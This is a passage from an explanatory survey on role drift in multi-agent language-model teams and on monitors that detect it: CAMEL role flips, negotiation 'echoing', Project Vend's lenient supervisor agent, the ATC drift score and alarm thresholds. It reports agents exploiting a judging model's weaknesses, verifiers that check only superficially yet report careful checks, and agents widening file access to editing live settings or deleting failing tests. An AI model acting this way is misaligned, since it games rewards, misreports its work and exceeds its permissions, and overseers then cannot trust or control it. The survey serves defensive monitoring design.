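Rewarding each part for being correct has had disappointing results. When Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer, the voters still did worse than a single model trained alone, and their accuracy still declined late in training. Zhang and colleagues added a score for each turn from a model that judges steps in mathematical reasoning, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to the agents exploiting the judging model's weaknesses. But their formula adds the score to a term that corrects for changes in the policy, instead of to the reward, so the collapse may be weak evidence about scoring turns in general.

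### Freezing some of the parts

A designer can also train one part and leave its partners unchanged. Zeng and colleagues cite two examples. Kimi K2.5, a model that directs sub-agents, was trained with the sub-agents frozen because joint training was unstable and it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result. In its main experiments, AggLM trains an aggregator on solutions from a fixed generator.

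Freezing a part stops it from drifting in training. It also prevents most recoding, because the trained part has to send messages that the frozen part can already use. Takeover is still possible, because a frozen solver can copy an answer out of a sub-question, and training would still reward the decomposer for putting one there. Substitution is also possible, as in Cao and colleagues' first pipeline, where the reader learned to attend less to the results of the keyword search even though the search was frozen throughout.

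## Watching for role drift while a language-model team runs

A frozen model cannot drift in training, but it can still leave its role during a run, as its role prompt becomes a smaller share of the text it reads. If the prompt has 300 words and each message has 150, the prompt makes up a third of the text after four messages and less than 4 per cent after fifty. This drift does not change the model's parameters, unlike the drift that Cao and colleagues found in training, so clearing the conversation should restore the original behaviour.

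### Agents that swap or copy roles

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of role drift. In this framework, two chatbots work through a task without a person. An "AI user" gives instructions one at a time, and an "AI assistant" answers each with a solution. Failures in early tests included role flipping, assistants that repeated their instructions, and conversations that never ended. The researchers added "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" to the assistant's prompt.

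*Under the Surface* (2024) detected flips in CAMEL conversations by searching for the labels "Instruction:" and "Solution:" in the wrong agent's messages. A message with neither label, such as an apology or empty praise, counted as an interruption, and a message with both counted as normal. The search would therefore have missed a takeover in which the AI user gave an instruction and then carried it out.

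In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or supplies. Each agent had private instructions and tools. In some conversations, the customer agent began to talk like the seller. In one, it put together a hotel package itself and the hotel's agent accepted, so neither agent was doing the customer's job.

Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of deal. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but 17 per cent of supply negotiations. Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less on average (32.8 per cent) than those that did not (37.7 per cent). GPT-5, the newest model tested, echoed in 2 to 10 per cent of conversations, so current models may do better than these averages suggest.

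None of this would show up in a completion score. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in conversations that ended in a deal, about 93 per cent of the total, so every case they found would have counted as a success. Because they left out the conversations that ended without a deal, we cannot tell from their figures whether echoing makes deals fall through.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that often ended before each agent had taken ten turns. This fits the idea that the role prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. But in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which echoed least, it began around turns 3 and 4. Customer agents also echoed more than seller agents, although both read the same conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the business's side of a conversation. A similar bias could explain some of CAMEL's role flips, since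 chatbots are trained far more on answering requests than on making them.

A language model labelled which conversations contained echoing, and its labels matched human labels on 91.1 per cent of a sample of 150. Errors at that rate matter little when the measured rate of echoing is 70 per cent, but they could account for much of a measured rate of 5 per cent.

Stricter prompts helped some models but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed in about two-thirds of conversations whatever its prompt. Requiring every reply to include a field stating the agent's role reduced echoing to 9 per cent, but that test excluded the Gemini models, so that figure is not directly comparable with the overall averages. Repeating the role every few turns made the conversations disordered.

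### Open breaches are rarer than empty checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Four of its categories relate to roles.

| Failure | Share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeys its role specification | 1.5 |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
| Verification is missing or incomplete | 8.2 |
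| Verification is incorrect | 9.1 |

Together, the two verification failures are more than eleven times as common as open disobedience. Some of these verifiers were bad at checking. Others checked only superficially, such as by confirming that a program compiled. This is substitution if the designer wanted them to check whether the program worked.

The 1.5 per cent is consistent with the much higher echoing rates because it is a share of failures rather than conversations, and most of these teams worked towards a common goal instead of bargaining. Disobedience can also do more harm than its frequency suggests. In ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, tightening the role specifications raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent.

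### A supervisor that approved almost everything

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices, where an AI agent called Claudius chose prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

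Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash, its chief executive.

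The approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash failed to supervise, because most of the requests might have been reasonable. The refunds are better evidence, since cutting discounts helps little if the shop loses the money another way. The fall in discounts can't be credited entirely to Cash, because Anthropic also introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions. The overnight chats look like drift during a run, but Cash may have been lenient from the start.

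Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. An agent that designed and sold merchandise was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role. Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding a supervisor.

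### Scoring each message

Maliha and colleagues built a monitor, called ATC, that examines each message before the other agents see it. It works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the message and its context into a list of numbers, z. Each role has its own region in the space of possible lists (strictly, a subspace), which the designer builds from a description of the role and examples of it.
2. D_out is the squared length of the part of z that lies outside the agent's own region.
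3. D_leak is the squared length of the part of z that lies in the combined region of all the other roles.
4. A classifier estimates what the message does, such as asserting, verifying or delegating. D_ling adds up its confidence in every act that the role does not permit.
5. D_logic counts breaches of the role contract, both prohibited actions and missing required ones.

The drift score is

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 × D_ling + 0.75 × D_logic.

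Suppose the space has only three directions, for planning, checking and citing evidence. The verifier's region covers checking and evidence, and the planner's covers planning and evidence. If the verifier sends a message that measures 0.8 on planning and 0.6 on checking, D_out and D_leak are both 0.8² = 0.64. Suppose the classifier is also 90 per cent confident that the message delegates work, which the verifier may not do, and the message breaks one rule. Then E = 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 2.48. A proper verifier message that measures 0.96 on checking and 0.28 on evidence still has a D_leak of 0.08, because planners cite evidence too.

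In a pilot, Maliha and colleagues labelled turns as stable or drifted with a fixed rubric and compared their average scores.

| Measure | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| D_out | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| D_leak | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| D_ling | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| D_logic | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Drift score E | 0.36 | 1.47 |

D_out and D_leak had a correlation of 0.76. Maliha and colleagues take this as evidence that agents that leave their own role tend to enter another agent's role. Part of the correlation may come from the geometry. In the three-direction example, the verifier can leave its region only by planning, so the two measures must rise together. A real team gets closer to that situation as the other roles cover more of the space.

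ATC also corrects messages. It finds a point in the agent's own region that is close to z and overlaps little with other roles, then has a language model rewrite the message to match that point. For example, an executor wrote, "I will update the shared memory to mark this request as approved." In the rewritten version, the executor waits for the memory-writer to update the record and for the verifier to confirm the approval.

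The table gives results for the hardest test, in which twelve agents from at least five model families carried out office workflows.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Turns judged in role (%) | Average drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2 | 67.4 | 0.41 |
| Role field in every message | 62.9 | 72.6 | 0.35 |
| Fixed order of communication | 66.8 | 78.2 | 0.29 |
| ATC | 76.4 | 93.5 | 0.11 |

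The last column is the weakest evidence, because the drift score also guides the correction it is used to evaluate. A rewrite that only picked up wording the encoder associates with the role would also lower the score. The average of 0.11 is well below even the 0.36 for ordinary stable turns in the pilot. The rise in role consistency from 78.2 to 93.5 per cent is more convincing, because a separate automated judge assessed it. The number of completed tasks depends least on how a role is defined.

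Giving each agent a second draft could explain some of the gain, but it is probably not the main reason, because a version that still rewrote messages but ignored the agent's own region completed only 68.2 per cent of tasks. A version with no rewriting completed 69.7 per cent, far more than role prompts alone, and it is hard to see what could have improved its messages.

The role field raised consistency by only 5.2 percentage points here, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found it very effective. This may be because the role "customer" defines most of what an agent should do in a negotiation, but "verifier" is less specific in a team that also has a critic, a monitor and an auditor.

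### Watching a window of interactions

A monitor can also look for gradual change over many messages. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes a stability index that combines twelve measures, including the consistency of answers, the choice of tools and how often people have to intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The monitor uses an agent team's first 20 interactions as a baseline, calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions, and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

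All of Rath's figures come from simulation, including those for the 847 workflows. Rath's list of limitations could be mistaken for a description of a deployment because it says the data come from financial services and span up to 18 months, but those months are simulated time. Simulated task success was 87.3 per cent in stable teams and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones. That gap follows from how the simulation models drift, so it isn't evidence of how often real teams drift or how much harm drift does.

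Role adherence is measured by the mutual information between the agent and the type of task it handles. Suppose a planner and a checker each take 25 of the 50 interactions in a window. If each sticks to its own job, an observer who knows which agent acted also knows which type of task it did, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the checker spends 5 of its 25 turns planning, the figure falls to 0.61 bits, so the measure can detect a fairly small takeover. But if the two agents swap jobs completely, it returns to 1 bit, as with the warehouse robots.

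Fifty interactions are also too few for a large team. With twelve equally active agents and twelve equally common task types, the estimate averages about 1.5 bits out of a possible 3.6 even when agents take tasks at random, because most agent-task pairs appear at most once. A designer can correct for this by shuffling the agents' names in the record, recalculating, and subtracting the result from the original estimate.

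Role adherence counts for only a twelfth of Rath's index. If a team that starts at 0.94 lost all role adherence and nothing else changed, the index would fall by 0.083, to about 0.86, which would not trigger the alarm. Role adherence is therefore worth watching separately.

The alarm may also come too late. Three non-overlapping windows take 150 interactions, but half of the simulated workflows had 127 or fewer. If each window instead starts one interaction after the last, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so requiring all three does little to prevent false alarms. Neither version would catch echoing, since those conversations ended after about 20 messages.

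### Setting an alarm threshold

The designer has to use labelled messages from the team being monitored to set the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. The pilot averages from Maliha and colleagues are a poor guide. If the team with role prompts only had scored like the pilot, with 67.4 per cent of turns at 0.36 and the rest at 1.47, its average would have been 0.72 instead of 0.41.

Suppose a team sends 1,000 messages a day, and people who read a full day's messages find 50 that are out of role. Reviewing an alarm takes 2 minutes, and repairing the damage from a missed message takes 20. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

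| Alarm when the score exceeds | Out-of-role messages caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real (%) | Minutes lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 190 | 20 | 516 |
| 0.8 | 43 | 38 | 53 | 302 |
| 1.1 | 35 | 10 | 78 | 390 |

The middle threshold takes the least time overall. If a missed message took more than about 63 minutes to repair, the lowest threshold would take less time, despite its 190 false alarms. The best threshold also depends on how common drift is. If only 5 messages in 1,000 were out of role, a threshold of 0.8 would still produce about 40 false alarms but catch only about 4 real cases, and reviewers might start to ignore the alarms.

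Waiting for several high scores reduces false alarms. Suppose the monitor checks each agent's messages in batches of ten and raises an alarm when at least three score above 0.8. An in-role message has a 4 per cent chance of scoring that high, so a batch of ten has about a 0.6 per cent chance of a false alarm. A day with no drift would then produce fewer than one false alarm on average, instead of 40. An agent that goes out of role in half its messages would still trigger the alarm in about 90 per cent of batches. These figures assume errors are independent, but in practice an unusual topic may produce several false high scores in a row.

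Checking messages in batches lets the first bad ones through. That may be acceptable when a verifier slips into planning, but not when an executor is about to mark a request as approved. A designer can check risky actions one at a time and use batches to notice gradual changes.

False alarms matter less when the response is an automatic rewrite. Maliha and colleagues tested a version of ATC that rewrote only messages scoring above 0.50. It rewrote 24.7 per cent of turns, and 85.1 per cent were then in role, compared with 93.5 per cent when ATC rewrote every message. Rewriting every message used only about 5 per cent more text than the fixed order of communication, so a low threshold makes sense for automatic rewrites. It still carries some risk, because about 6 per cent of the corrections did harm in an audit of turns where roles legitimately overlapped.

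### What a message monitor misses

A message can fit its sender's role and still achieve nothing. Seymour Cash's job was to approve requests, so a monitor that scored the approvals one by one would find no breach. It would also find none in a verifier that reports a careful check after looking only at whether the code compiles. Finding out whether a supervisor or verifier is working requires an intervention test on the running team, in which someone inserts requests it should refuse or answers it should reject and counts how many it catches.

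A monitor can also miss a part whose function was wrong from the start. Rath's method treats the first 20 interactions as normal, so a checker that plans from its first turn looks stable. ATC compares messages with the written role instead, and should flag this checker. Zeng and colleagues trained an evaluator that rejected answers mainly because they were cut off. ATC would probably miss this problem, because the evaluator's messages would still look like verdicts.

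Some breaches are actions that never appear in a message. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give the example of a coding team in which permission to inspect files gradually becomes permission to edit the settings of a live system. An agent might also delete a failing test while cleaning up, and the team's final report would still look fine.

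They propose checking every critical action, before it runs, against a current record of what each agent may do. A debugging agent could be allowed to run tests, and a cleanup agent to delete only temporary files. If either agent tried to delete a test, the check would block it, however the agent justified the action. This guarantee holds only if every critical action goes through the check and the check correctly predicts what the action will do. The check also protects only roles that depend on access to tools. It would not stop a verifier from writing plans, because that requires no special permission.
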